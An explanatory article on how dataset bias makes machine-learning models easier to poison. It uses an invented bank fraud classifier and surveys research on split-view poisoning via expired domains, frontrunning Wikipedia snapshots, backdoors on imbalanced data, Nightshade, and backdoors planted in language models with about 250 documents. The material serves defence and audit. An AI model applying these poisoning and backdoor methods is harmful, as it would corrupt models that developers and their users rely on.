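# Dataset bias as an entry point for data poisoning, and how to detect it before an attack

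## What dataset bias and data poisoning are

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing some of those examples so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the examples and the situation they ought to represent, and it usually arises without any attacker. Some biases make poisoning easier to carry out or harder to notice, and an inspector may be able to find them before anyone exploits them.

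### A fraud classifier and its three datasets

Suppose a bank wants a classifier that sorts card payments into fraudulent and legitimate. (The example and its figures are invented.) The bank has one million past payments, each labeled using customer complaints or by the bank's own investigators, and 2,000 of them are labeled "fraud". The bank shuffles the records and splits them into a training set of 700,000 payments, a validation set of 150,000 and a test set of 150,000. These sets contain roughly 1,400, 300 and 300 payments labeled "fraud", respectively.

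During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the outputs match the labels in the training set as closely as possible. The bank then runs several versions of the model on the validation set to pick the best one and choose settings such as the threshold, the score above which it blocks a payment. It uses the test set only after making these choices, to estimate how the chosen version will do on new payments. The EU's AI Act similarly defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation" of a system before it reaches the market, according to the annotated text of *Article 10* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

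An attacker can use false labels differently in each set. False labels in the training set change what the model learns. False labels in the validation set change which version of the model the bank picks. If someone has relabelled frauds as legitimate there, catching them counts as a false alarm, and the bank may choose too high a threshold. False labels in the test set don't affect the model, but they change the bank's estimate of how well it works. Because the bank shuffled a single pool to make the three sets, errors in the pool, whether accidental or planted, appear in all three in about the same proportion, so a model that has learned the errors can score well on the test by repeating them.

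### Forms of dataset bias

Bias distorts a result systematically, whereas random error "balances out on the average". NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, borrows this standard definition. If the bank drew a thousand payments at random, the share of fraud would come out a little high or a little low, and more draws would correct it. If the bank recorded only payments by customers who use its phone app, more draws would not correct the bias.

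Class imbalance is the easiest form of dataset bias to measure. The bank has 998,000 legitimate payments and 2,000 fraudulent ones, an imbalance ratio of 499, so a model that labeled every payment legitimate would be 99.8% accurate. If one payment in 500 really is fraudulent, the dataset is representative and the imbalance may not strictly be a bias. It still belongs on the list because the model has few frauds to learn from either way. Whether this helps an attacker has to be tested separately.

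Missing groups are harder to see. If only 20 of the 2,000 frauds involve gift cards, about three of them land in the test set. A model that misses all three loses one percentage point of its fraud detection rate and 0.002 percentage points of its accuracy, and nobody reading the headline figures would notice either loss. A group can also be present in the training set but absent from the test set, for instance when the bank enters a new country and keeps using last year's test set.

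A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the dataset but not in the task. Under the formal definition in the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), someone first decides which input features are relevant to the task when it is solved as intended. Any correlation between the label and a feature outside that set is then spurious. The survey rejects an earlier definition that tied the term to features with no predictive value, because even a perfect correlation can be spurious. In its running example, a set of bird photographs shows waterbirds mostly against water. The background is irrelevant if the task is to recognise the bird, but relevant if the task is to recognise the habitat. Statistics alone therefore cannot show whether a correlation is spurious, and someone who knows the task has to judge which features are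 relevant.

The survey also separates correlations by origin. World-induced correlations exist outside the dataset, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Sampling-induced correlations come from how the data was gathered, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The bank's data might contain a sampling-induced correlation if most of last year's fraud reports came through one payment processor whose system drops the pence from every amount. Round amounts would then predict fraud. A model that relies on this has learned a shortcut, and ordinary training doesn't discourage it because the labels contain only the right answers, not the reasons for them.

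Labels are skewed when their errors go in one direction. If the bank's investigators check only payments that an older system flagged, any fraud that system missed stays labeled "legitimate" unless the customer complains. Customers who rarely read their statements rarely complain, so the new model learns to classify similar fraud as legitimate.

Duplicates make some examples count more than once. According to NSA's guidance, copies are often hard to find because they differ slightly in formatting, an abbreviation or a typing error. The guidance also warns that duplicates cause overfitting, where a model memorises its examples and does worse on new ones. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, the test measures memorisation instead of performance on new examples. Under the same guidance, developers should keep the training, validation and test sets free of overlap.

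### Forms of poisoning

Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. In its simplest version the attacker looks for poison examples X_p, out of the set C of changes within the attacker's power, that

minimise L(F(x_t, θ′), y_adv), where θ′ is the θ that minimises L(F(X_p ∪ X_c, θ), Y).

The inner part is the developer's ordinary training, which finds the parameters θ that minimize the model F's error, measured by L, on the clean examples X_c and the poison together, given their labels Y. In the outer part, the attacker wants the trained model, with parameters θ′, to give the answer y_adv on a chosen case x_t. The attacker rarely has any control over X_c, but X_c still affects the trained model, and where it is sparse or unbalanced, it counteracts the poison less. This is the basic reason to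 expect bias and poisoning to interact.

Attackers' aims differ, and so does the trace that each leaves in an ordinary test on clean data:

| Aim | What it would mean for the fraud classifier | Trace in the test score |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | The model misses more fraud of every kind, or blocks more honest customers | A visible drop |
| Single target | One particular payment gets through | None, unless a similar payment is in the test set |
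| Subpopulation | Fraud involving gift cards gets through; the rest behaves normally | A tiny drop, if the test contains the group at all |
| Backdoor | Any payment with a certain order reference gets through | None, unless a test payment happens to contain the reference |

Published attacks exist at both ends of this range. Goldblum and colleagues describe one on the spam filter SpamBayes, in which messages labelled as spam contained many words from legitimate mail, so the filter began to score legitimate mail in general as more likely to be spam. Another, Venomave, made a speech recogniser misrecognise one digit spoken by one person. They also include an attack meant to make a model less fair across a population, so bias can be the goal of poisoning as well as its entry point. They divide attacks mainly by whether the attacker has to act again once the model is in use. A backdoor needs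 someone to present the trigger, the feature that sets off the planted behaviour, while a training-only attack needs no further action. In its 2023 taxonomy, NIST, the US standards institute, divides poisoning attacks into availability poisoning (general degradation), targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning and model poisoning, which tampers with the model rather than the data.

Whatever the aim, an attacker might add, change or remove data. An outsider might add records by opening accounts and making payments. An employee with database access might change labels. Someone else might remove fraud reports from the file, which leaves no suspicious record to find.

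Clean-label poisoning passes a review that compares each label with its picture, because every altered example still has a label that looks correct. In the version that Goldblum and colleagues trace to Shafahi and colleagues (2018), the attacker balances two competing goals when altering a picture. Its pixels must stay close enough to the original that a person sees nothing odd, but the model's internal representation of it must move towards that of another picture, the target. The model then tends to put the target in the wrong class.

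The 2024 survey describes a backdoor trigger as an extra input feature that the attacker has correlated with a label, although the correlation does not exist in the world. The trigger is therefore a kind of dataset bias: a sampling-induced misleading correlation that someone introduced on purpose. An inspector who discovers that round amounts predict fraud cannot tell from the correlation alone whether a careless import or an attacker produced it. Even a deliberately planted pattern may not be hostile, since some developers use such patterns as watermarks to prove ownership of a model. A pattern in unaltered data can also work as a trigger although nobody planted it, which is called a natural backdoor.

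### Three senses of "before an attack"

People who promise to detect a problem "before an attack" may have any of three moments in mind.

*Measuring vulnerability* happens before any data has been poisoned. The bank trusts its records and asks how many false ones it would take to get gift-card fraud past the model. The answer is an estimate of the poisoning budget an attacker would need, and it depends on the training method as well as the data. One way to make this estimate is through differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much a few examples can change the model. Goldblum and colleagues cite work that derived bounds on the vulnerability of recommendation systems trained this way. Knowledge of bias is most useful when measuring vulnerability, because the groups with few records and the odd correlations are already in the data.

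*Screening* checks data that may contain poison before a model is trained on it. The bank has received a batch from a payment processor and wants to find the false records. Bias makes this harder. The agencies recommend algorithms that flag "statistically deviant patterns" for removal, but 20 genuine gift-card frauds among a million payments are also statistically deviant. Removing them would widen the gap that an attacker might want to use.

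*Testing* examines a possibly poisoned model before anyone uses it. The bank may have bought the model from a vendor and never seen the data. Testing is the last chance to detect a training-only attack before it does harm, since the harm starts on the first day of use. A backdoor does no damage until the attacker presents the trigger, so a test can come long after the poisoning and still be in time.

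Goldblum and colleagues describe detection as finding corrupted examples (screening) and flagging corrupted models (testing). Success at screening, testing or estimating vulnerability is little evidence of success at the other two. A model trained on records nobody has tampered with can still be badly exposed to poisoning in the next batch, and a low vulnerability estimate doesn't show that earlier batches were free of tampering.

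### Bias and poisoning in official texts

The agencies' May 2025 guidance comes close to connecting dataset bias with data poisoning. Its chapter on "maliciously modified data" lists statistical bias and duplicates alongside poisoning, and it calls good data security a key to reducing bias. But the agencies don't warn that bias might help an attacker. They describe the harm as lost accuracy and effectiveness, and to address it they recommend regular audits, representative data, separate datasets, attention to edge cases, and a collection of biased outputs to learn from. As a rule of thumb, they say slow change suggests data drift (the gradual change of inputs over time) and abrupt change suggests poisoning, but they offer no such rule for telling poisoning from bias.

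One of the agencies' remedies for poisoning is to add more clean data, which they write makes training more robust as long as the poisoned examples are few. They give this advice for the dataset as a whole. Fifty false records are a negligible share of 700,000 payments, but they would far outnumber 14 gift-card frauds. If the advice were applied group by group, a coverage audit would also serve as a security measure.

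The EU's AI Act covers dataset bias and data poisoning in separate articles, both for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 10*, in its current wording, requires developers to examine training, validation and testing sets for biases likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. It also calls for "sufficiently representative" data and a record of their origin, which would both help against poisoning, though the article does not mention it. The European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, calls for measures, where appropriate, against "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set". That phrase leaves out validation and testing sets. A broader duty in the same paragraph, to resist outsiders who exploit a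 system's vulnerabilities, may well cover them, but a developer who works from the article's list of attacks could miss them. Article 15 mentions bias only for systems that keep learning after release, where biased outputs might feed back into the system.

Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. For AI in products covered by the safety laws of Annex I, it moved the start to 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the original date as 2 August 2026. Most systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

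The same law also separates the two duties a little further. Systems that meet certain conditions of another regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act, now count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but this does not count towards Article 10. A new Article 4a lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where that is strictly necessary to find and correct the biases that Article 10 describes. As worded, it would not let a developer process such data purely to learn which groups an attacker could target. Technical standards are being divided the same way. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists one draft for the cybersecurity of AI systems (prEN 18282) and another for bias (prEN 18283).

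The bank's classifier would probably fall outside both articles. The passage on credit scoring in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, this exemption covers any system whose main purpose is fraud detection. If the bank trained a credit-scoring model on the same million payments, that model would have to comply with both articles.

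## Finding which data an outsider can change

Every kind of poisoning requires access to the data, so an audit starts with a source inventory, which lists everything that feeds the training, validation and test sets. For each source, the inspector records who can write to it, when and how much they can write, and who would notice. This takes little work compared with statistical screening because it doesn't require looking at individual examples.

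Completing the list can be hard. The security firm Trail of Bits warns in *Datasig* (2025) that after an attack, most organisations can't say what data they used to train the model.

### Who can write to each kind of source

Common Crawl, a free archive of mass-downloaded public web pages, supplies most of the text in many language models' training data. Anyone with a website can add text to it, and many people without one can do so through public comments on other sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 pages from the archive and found public comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced the comments with their own text in downloaded copies, leaving the live web unchanged, and ran the pages through a developer's usual processing. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages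 with those comments passed filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates suggests that planted comments would survive processing on about 0.13% of crawled pages. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a corpus built mostly from Common Crawl.

The 0.13% is the share of the crawl open to commenters as a group. A single attacker would reach less of it, since some sites require an account and some moderators delete spam. Advertisers can come off the list because Graf and colleagues found that the content of automatically placed adverts doesn't appear in the extracted text.

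Some website owners who object to AI companies' scraping already use tools that feed crawlers endless generated pages or code with deliberate mistakes. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in Common Crawl, and one such page in FineWeb, a released training dataset. They also tested code from Poison Fountain, one of these tools. Two thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters check format, not correctness, so an inspector shouldn't enter "automatic filter" under "who would notice".

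Crowdsourced pages such as Wikipedia's are open to almost everyone, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Timing matters more there than access.

Unlike people who write web pages, contractors who label data usually can't change the records, but they choose the labels the model learns from. Nobody will notice that a contractor's labels are biased unless a second person labels some of the same records.

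Outsiders can directly influence a model if its developer trains it on user feedback. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company shut down after 16 hours because trolls had led it to post offensive tweets. Under the NSA's guidance, feedback has to meet the same security standards as training data, and developers should retest the model each time they add feedback.

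The seller's staff can write to purchased data, and so can anyone who can write to the seller's own sources, so the inventory has to follow the data upstream. The same guidance advises buyers to consider asking for formal certification that a dataset is free of *known* compromised data. This certification is useful, but a seller could sign it honestly without ever having checked the data.

### Links that point to changed content

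*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) has the best-known measurements of what outsiders can change. It covers two weaknesses, one in lists of links and one in scheduled snapshots.

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures from the original sites. If the registration of one of those domains lapses, someone else can register it and serve any picture from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning* because later users get a different image from the one the dataset's owner saw. The attacker controls the pictures but not the captions, whereas a labeling contractor controls only the labels.

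The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets and priced the expired ones. For $60 a year, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between roughly 0.01% of some newer datasets and 0.6% of FaceScrub, a set of face photographs from 2014. Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have expired. But COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and $1,000 would have been enough to control 0.1% of it on the day it was released.

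To test whether this share would be enough, they ran the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images hosted on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total, and the model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials. They also actually bought some of the domains, returned only error messages, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

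They found no sign that anyone had done it. In the one dataset for which they had the original images, only a single domain had both a new owner and different images, and the new owner was a speculator serving adverts. The search ended in 2022 and covered two datasets, so it can't rule out later attacks or attacks elsewhere. Criminals buy expired domains for other purposes. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) cites a campaign in which criminals took over a defunct analytics service's domain and used it to steal card details from customers of more than 40 online shops.

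Fraud data has the same weakness, and its links go out of date faster. According to *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), phishing domains often survive for less than 24 hours, and security firms redirect some of them to harmless pages. When the reviewers checked 50 websites from datasets of scam and spam messages, nearly all were benign. A few domains had registration dates years later than the dataset itself, though the reviewers attributed this to mixed dataset versions. A developer who visits such links today to extract features records whatever the current owner serves.

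### Edits made just before a snapshot

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asks developers not to crawl the live site and publishes complete copies instead. When Carlini and colleagues studied these copies, the foundation began making the English one on the 1st and 20th of each month, using parallel programs that went through the articles in numerical order over almost a day. Someone who knew the order and the usual pace could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made shortly before then would be included in the copy and stay there even if a volunteer removed it from the live page minutes later. The researchers call this *frontrunning*.

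"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates, for every English Wikipedia article, the chance that a well-timed edit would be included in a snapshot before a volunteer reverted it. The average was 6.5%. The estimate is based on 18 months of public editing history, in which about a third of reversions took more than an hour, and involved no actual edits. In other languages the average ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias examined were more exposed than the English one.

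NSA's guidance repeats the 6.5% figure as the share of Wikipedia that attackers could poison. That reading is generous because the estimate ignores limits on how fast one account can edit. Carlini and colleagues expected these limits and bans to keep an attacker well below 6.5%. However, the estimate also assumes one attempt per article, so an attacker who cared about only a few pages and kept trying could exceed 6.5% on those pages. For targeted attacks, this possible underestimate is more worrying than the overestimate.

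### What the dataset owners have changed

The researchers notified the owners of all ten datasets, and six now come with a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged, but users have to turn the check on. Three large datasets that appeared after the study's first release had no hashes.

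LAION, the non-profit behind several of the datasets, computed hashes for its five-billion-image collection, LAION-5B, in early 2023, a step that LAION (2024) credits to the study. It withdrew the collection that December because it contained links to suspected child abuse images. The hashes then helped LAION find and remove 2,236 suspect links without opening them. It released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The links come from crawls up to September 2022, so the hashes record what each address served some months or years after collection. If someone had bought a domain and replaced its images in between, the hashes would match the replacements, and a hash check would accept them.

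Wikimedia has changed its schedule, though apparently not for security. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a public work log, records a decision in January 2026 to drop the mid-month copy and publish files from a new system. A reply to The Anome in *SQL metadata files problem* confirms that database files now come out once a month, on the 1st. An attacker has fewer chances but still knows the date. The new system builds its files from a central data table, so the 6.5% figure may not apply to them. The developers said they had no plan to stop making the older file of current article text, which people who build text datasets commonly use. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on the new files or the older one.

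### Controls, their costs and their gaps

Hashes take little compute, but checking them discards usable data. Website owners often resize, crop and recompress pictures, and a hash check rejects these images along with maliciously changed ones. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and 1.8 million of those no longer matched their original hashes. In LAION-400M, about 183 million of 408 million images (45%) had changed within roughly nine months. The researchers had no original files to hash for that dataset, so they used a model to compare the images. A *perceptual* hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can craft a picture that passes it.

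A hash check stops an attacker who buys a domain from replacing its images, because the downloader discards any file whose hash doesn't match. The attacker can still delete the images, which could matter a good deal for a class with twenty examples but hardly matters for one with a million.

Storing copies avoids the problem of changing links. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) archived its images for this reason, noting that about 38% of web pages from 2013 had vanished a decade later. Most owners of large datasets can't do the same because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Where copies exist, the dataset's address can be a hash of its contents, as in *ScatSpotter* (2024), a set of photographs for detecting dog waste. Any change to the data then produces a new address.

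Dataset owners who keep only links can at least recheck them. *VisoGender* (2023), which introduces a small test set for gender bias, commits to checking its links every six months and looking at a random sample of the images. Registration records also show which domains are about to expire or have just changed owners. These records raise some false alarms. Carlini and colleagues found two domains that seemed to have new owners, but the original owners had renewed them after the registrations lapsed.

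An attacker who can change both a file and its stored hash can defeat a hash check. Digital signatures prevent this because only the holder of a secret key can produce one. NSA guidance recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign their revision. Most of the work is in issuing keys to every supplier and contractor and keeping those keys safe. A signature proves only that nobody has altered the data since it was signed, so a supplier can still put a valid signature on false records.

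An append-only log keeps every version of each item. It won't stop a false entry, but once somebody finds one, they can use the log to find what else came from the same person. Somebody has to read the log, and storage grows quickly because, under the guidance, every permanently resized or cropped image becomes a new entry. The rule against deletion also conflicts with the need to remove old material.

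The owner can counter frontrunning by randomising the order of a snapshot or holding it back for review. If volunteers need 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the snapshot covers articles in random order over 24 hours, a single edit at a random moment fails for about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). Holding each article for a day and then applying trusted editors' corrections also works, because volunteers revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, but it makes the data older. Neither method stops someone who repeats the edit from many accounts, picks a page nobody watches, or makes a change that looks correct to a reader.

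General web crawls have no trusted original to hash and no editors to correct malicious changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest relying on agreement between sites, for example by keeping a picture and caption only if they appear together on many of them. An attacker would then need many sites too, but one person can run several, and sites copy from each other. The larger problem is with rare subjects. A picture of an obscure plant may appear on only one honest site, so the rule either removes it or makes an exception that an attacker could exploit. The guidance recommends that organisations not use crawled data if they can't vet it properly.

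### When one source supplies most of a class

A developer can't check whether sources agree if all the data for a class comes from one source. The developer's collection method can cause this unintentionally, and then whoever can write to that source controls what the model learns about the class.

Carlini and colleagues point out that multilingual BERT, an early language model, learned its 104 languages entirely from Wikipedia. Datasets in languages other than English tend to depend more heavily on Wikipedia, and most of those Wikipedias were also easier to frontrun. The smaller languages have both weaknesses, and a figure for the whole dataset would hide them.

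Such concentration can also grow over time. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that between 2023 and 2024, more than 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4, a widely used text dataset, became fully closed to crawlers. The sources that remain open then make up more of any new crawl. Hash checks can also increase concentration if the images they reject come mostly from one group of sites.

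An inspector can measure this by adding a column to the inventory that gives, for each class or group, the largest share of examples from a single source. The calculation requires a record of where each example came from, but no model.

### An inventory for the fraud classifier

Suppose the bank's own systems recorded 920,000 of its million payments, and a payment processor sent the other 80,000 in monthly batches. A contractor that sorts customers' complaints into fraud and ordinary disputes supplied 1,500 of the 2,000 "fraud" labels, and the bank's investigators supplied the other 500. (These figures are also invented.) The bank has also bought a list of scam websites, and it plans to train the next version of the model on customers' replies to "Was this you?" alerts. Because the bank shuffled all its data into one pool, every existing source contributed to all three sets.

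| Source | Who can write to it | When | How much | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's payment records | Any customer or merchant, by making payments | At any time | 920,000 payments, 3 of the 20 gift-card frauds | Nobody, unless the older system flags the payment |
| The processor's batches | The processor's staff, or an intruder there | Until the monthly import | 80,000 payments, 17 of the 20 gift-card frauds | Nobody; the import checks only the format |
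| Complaints | Customers, by complaining or keeping quiet; the contractor's staff | Until the bank copies the labels | 1,500 "fraud" labels | A second reader, for one complaint in 50 |
| Investigators' labels | Ten employees | At any time, including later edits | 500 "fraud" labels | A colleague, if the edit leaves a trace |
| Replies to alerts | Whoever is holding the customer's phone | Within minutes of the alert | Nothing yet; every reply in the next version | The customer, on reading the statement |
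| List of scam websites | The seller; the present owners of the domains | Until the bank visits the links | One feature of each online payment | Nobody |

The processor supplies only 8% of the payments and, at the usual rate of fraud, about 160 of the 2,000 frauds, but it supplies 85% of the gift-card frauds. Someone with access to its batches could leave out 17 records, and the model would learn almost nothing about gift-card fraud. A signature on the batch wouldn't help if the change came before the signing. Comparing each batch with the bank's ledger would help, because the ledger independently records what money left which account.

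Replies to fraud alerts resemble Wikipedia's snapshots because a false one can be collected before anyone corrects it. A thief with a stolen phone can confirm a fraudulent payment at once, but the customer may take weeks to object. If the bank waits 60 days before using a reply as a label, most honest objections will arrive in time. The delay removes some of the exposure to poisoning, but it also keeps the model two months behind on new kinds of fraud.

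The bank should require signed edits to the investigators' labels and record them in an append-only log. It should also save a copy of each page on the list of scam websites when it buys the list, and discard any page whose domain has changed owners since the seller reported it.

One supplier still provides 17 of the 20 gift-card frauds. The ledger can show that a payment is missing, but not whether a payment that arrived was fraudulent or whether the processor described it correctly. To check either, the bank needs gift-card cases from another source, such as a different processor or the card networks' fraud reports.

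## How rare classes and thinly covered topics lower the cost of an attack

The bank can use the source inventory to see who could add false gift-card records. The number of false records they would need depends far more on how many genuine gift-card records there are than on the million other payments in the dataset.

Suppose a file of 100,000 records includes a class with 200 clean examples and 50 false ones. The false records make up 0.05% of the file but 20% of the class (50 of 250). In general, an attacker who wants a share *s* of a class with *n* clean examples needs

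p = n × s / (1 − s)

false records. For a 20% share, that is a quarter of *n*: 50 records against 200 clean ones, or 5,000 against 20,000. The size of the file doesn't appear in the formula, so a developer who doubles the dataset without adding to the class hasn't made the attack any more expensive.

Each training example mostly changes how the model treats similar inputs, so a grocery payment has little effect on how it scores a gift-card payment. The clean examples that counteract an attacker's false records are therefore mainly those that resemble the target, whatever label the false records carry. If the false records are gift-card payments labelled "legitimate", the 14 real gift-card frauds in the training set counteract them, although a count by label would show them only as a small addition to 698,600 legitimate payments.

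The formula gives a share of the examples, not a chance of success. For that, one needs experiments.

### Experiments on imbalanced image sets

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, measured how class imbalance affects a backdoor attack. They kept all the zeros in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and cut the other nine digits down to give imbalance ratios of 2, 10, 100 and 200. They took 18 pictures of the rarer digits, added a trigger to each, and relabelled them as zeros. The number of poisoned pictures stayed at 18, but the attack success rate rose with the imbalance ratio.

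Cutting nine classes also shrinks the dataset. At a ratio of 200, about 6,200 of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures remain, so the same 18 poisoned pictures rise from 0.03% of the data to 0.3%. Lin and colleagues therefore ran another comparison with the poisoned share fixed at 0.3%. The imbalanced set was still easier to backdoor, even though it had 18 poisoned pictures and the balanced set had about 180. This may be because the imbalanced set had more poisoned pictures relative to the size of each rare class. Spread evenly, 18 pictures come to two for each rare digit, which has about 30 pictures in all. The balanced set has about 6,000 pictures of each digit, and 180 poisoned pictures come to 20 per digit.

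The size of the effect depends on how strong the trigger is, meaning how much it changes the picture. These are Lin and colleagues' success rates on MNIST with 0.3% of the data poisoned:

| Imbalance ratio | Faint trigger | Medium trigger | Strong trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (balanced) | 14.3% | 39.2% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 15.4% | 49.4% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 23.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
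| 200 | 36.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

Imbalance mattered most for the medium trigger, and most of the change came between ratios of 10 and 100. The strong trigger worked even on balanced data. With the faint trigger, some of the rise may not come from the attack, because a model trained on very few sevens will misclassify some of them as zeros without any trigger, and each such error counts as a success. Subtracting the error rate on the same pictures without the trigger would correct for this. These errors can't explain much of the jump from 49% to 100%, since the model still separated clean digits almost perfectly at a ratio of 100.

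Developers often compensate for class imbalance during training, but this does little to stop this attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Lin and colleagues tried logit adjustment, which corrects a model's scores for how common each class is. At an imbalance ratio of 200, the attack's success rate fell only from 99.7% to 94.3%. The correction helps the model handle rare classes better but adds no clean examples to them. Many methods for detecting poisoned examples also perform worse on imbalanced data.

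### When imbalance hinders the attacker

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, argue nearly the opposite, that "long-tailed" data, with a few very common classes and many rare ones, makes backdoors harder to plant. They assume a more powerful attacker than Lin and colleagues do, one who trains the model and then hands it to the victim. But the attacker's goal is also more ambitious, because the trigger has to work on pictures from every class.

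An attacker who picks pictures to poison at random will get most of them from the common classes and hardly any from the rare ones, so the model has few chances to learn that the trigger should override a rare class. If the target label is a common class, the model has to fit two very different kinds of picture under it. If it is a rare class, the poisoned pictures outnumber the genuine ones, and the model may no longer learn the class properly. Developers with long-tailed data also often train on cropped, rotated or otherwise altered copies of their pictures, and strong alterations can make the trigger hard to recognise.

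Pang and colleagues used this analysis to design an attack that gets around these obstacles, and it outperformed earlier attacks on two long-tailed benchmarks. Imbalance may therefore stop a careless attacker, but it isn't a reliable defence.

The two studies differ mainly in which pictures the attacker poisons and how the labels change. Lin and colleagues' attacker chose rare digits and relabelled them as the most common class, which an imbalanced model already tends to predict when it's wrong. Pang and colleagues' attacker chose pictures at random and needed the trigger to work everywhere. For the bank, getting fraud classified as legitimate resembles the first case. An attacker who wanted honest payments blocked would be working against the model's bias and would probably need to poison more records. That kind of attack can still succeed, since Lin and colleagues also aimed backdoors at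 the rarest class in CIFAR-10, and these worked more than 90% of the time. But they chose the attack's strength to reach that level, so the result doesn't show that targeting the rarest class was as easy as targeting the most common one.

### Concept sparsity in image generators

An image generator learns from captioned pictures rather than a fixed list of classes, so the clean examples that matter for "a castle" are the pictures whose captions mention castles. Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago called the shortage of such examples *concept sparsity* when they introduced Nightshade, a tool for artists who don't want companies training on their work, in 2023. Nightshade uses clean-label poisoning, in which the caption still looks right but a generator trained on the altered picture learns to associate that caption with something else.

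In a collection of about 600 million captioned images, more than nine in ten concepts each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images. Fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open image generator at the time, responded to a chosen prompt. The damage also spread to related concepts, so there is no clear boundary between the clean examples that matter and the rest.

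Sparsity is only part of the explanation, because even 0.04% of 600 million is 240,000 images, far more than 100. Nightshade also optimises each image to affect training more than an ordinary mislabelled image would, so the formula above can overestimate how many records a skilled attacker needs.

### The 250-document result

Developers pretrain a language model by having it predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in vast amounts of mostly public text. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a certain percentage of this text, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through its training data. The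 larger models were trained on more text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

The attack planted a simple behaviour, which was to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, while 100 were too few. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

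This result may be due to a lack of clean examples that compete with the poison. Ordinary pages don't contain the attacker's phrase, so the clean data has no examples of what should normally follow it, and a bigger corpus adds none. In that sense, a backdoor with an unusual trigger is an extreme case of a thinly covered topic. The experiments fit this explanation but don't prove it.

Loss of general quality behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of a language model's training tokens and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. (Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text worse.) They found approximately

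Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here the share is what matters. If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the dataset grows tenfold, ε falls to a tenth and the damage shrinks, other things being equal.

### Limits of the result and later tests

The figure of 250 poisoned documents may not hold for every attack or model, because Souly and colleagues tested backdoors that are easy to learn, and their largest model was small compared with today's leading ones. They didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German.

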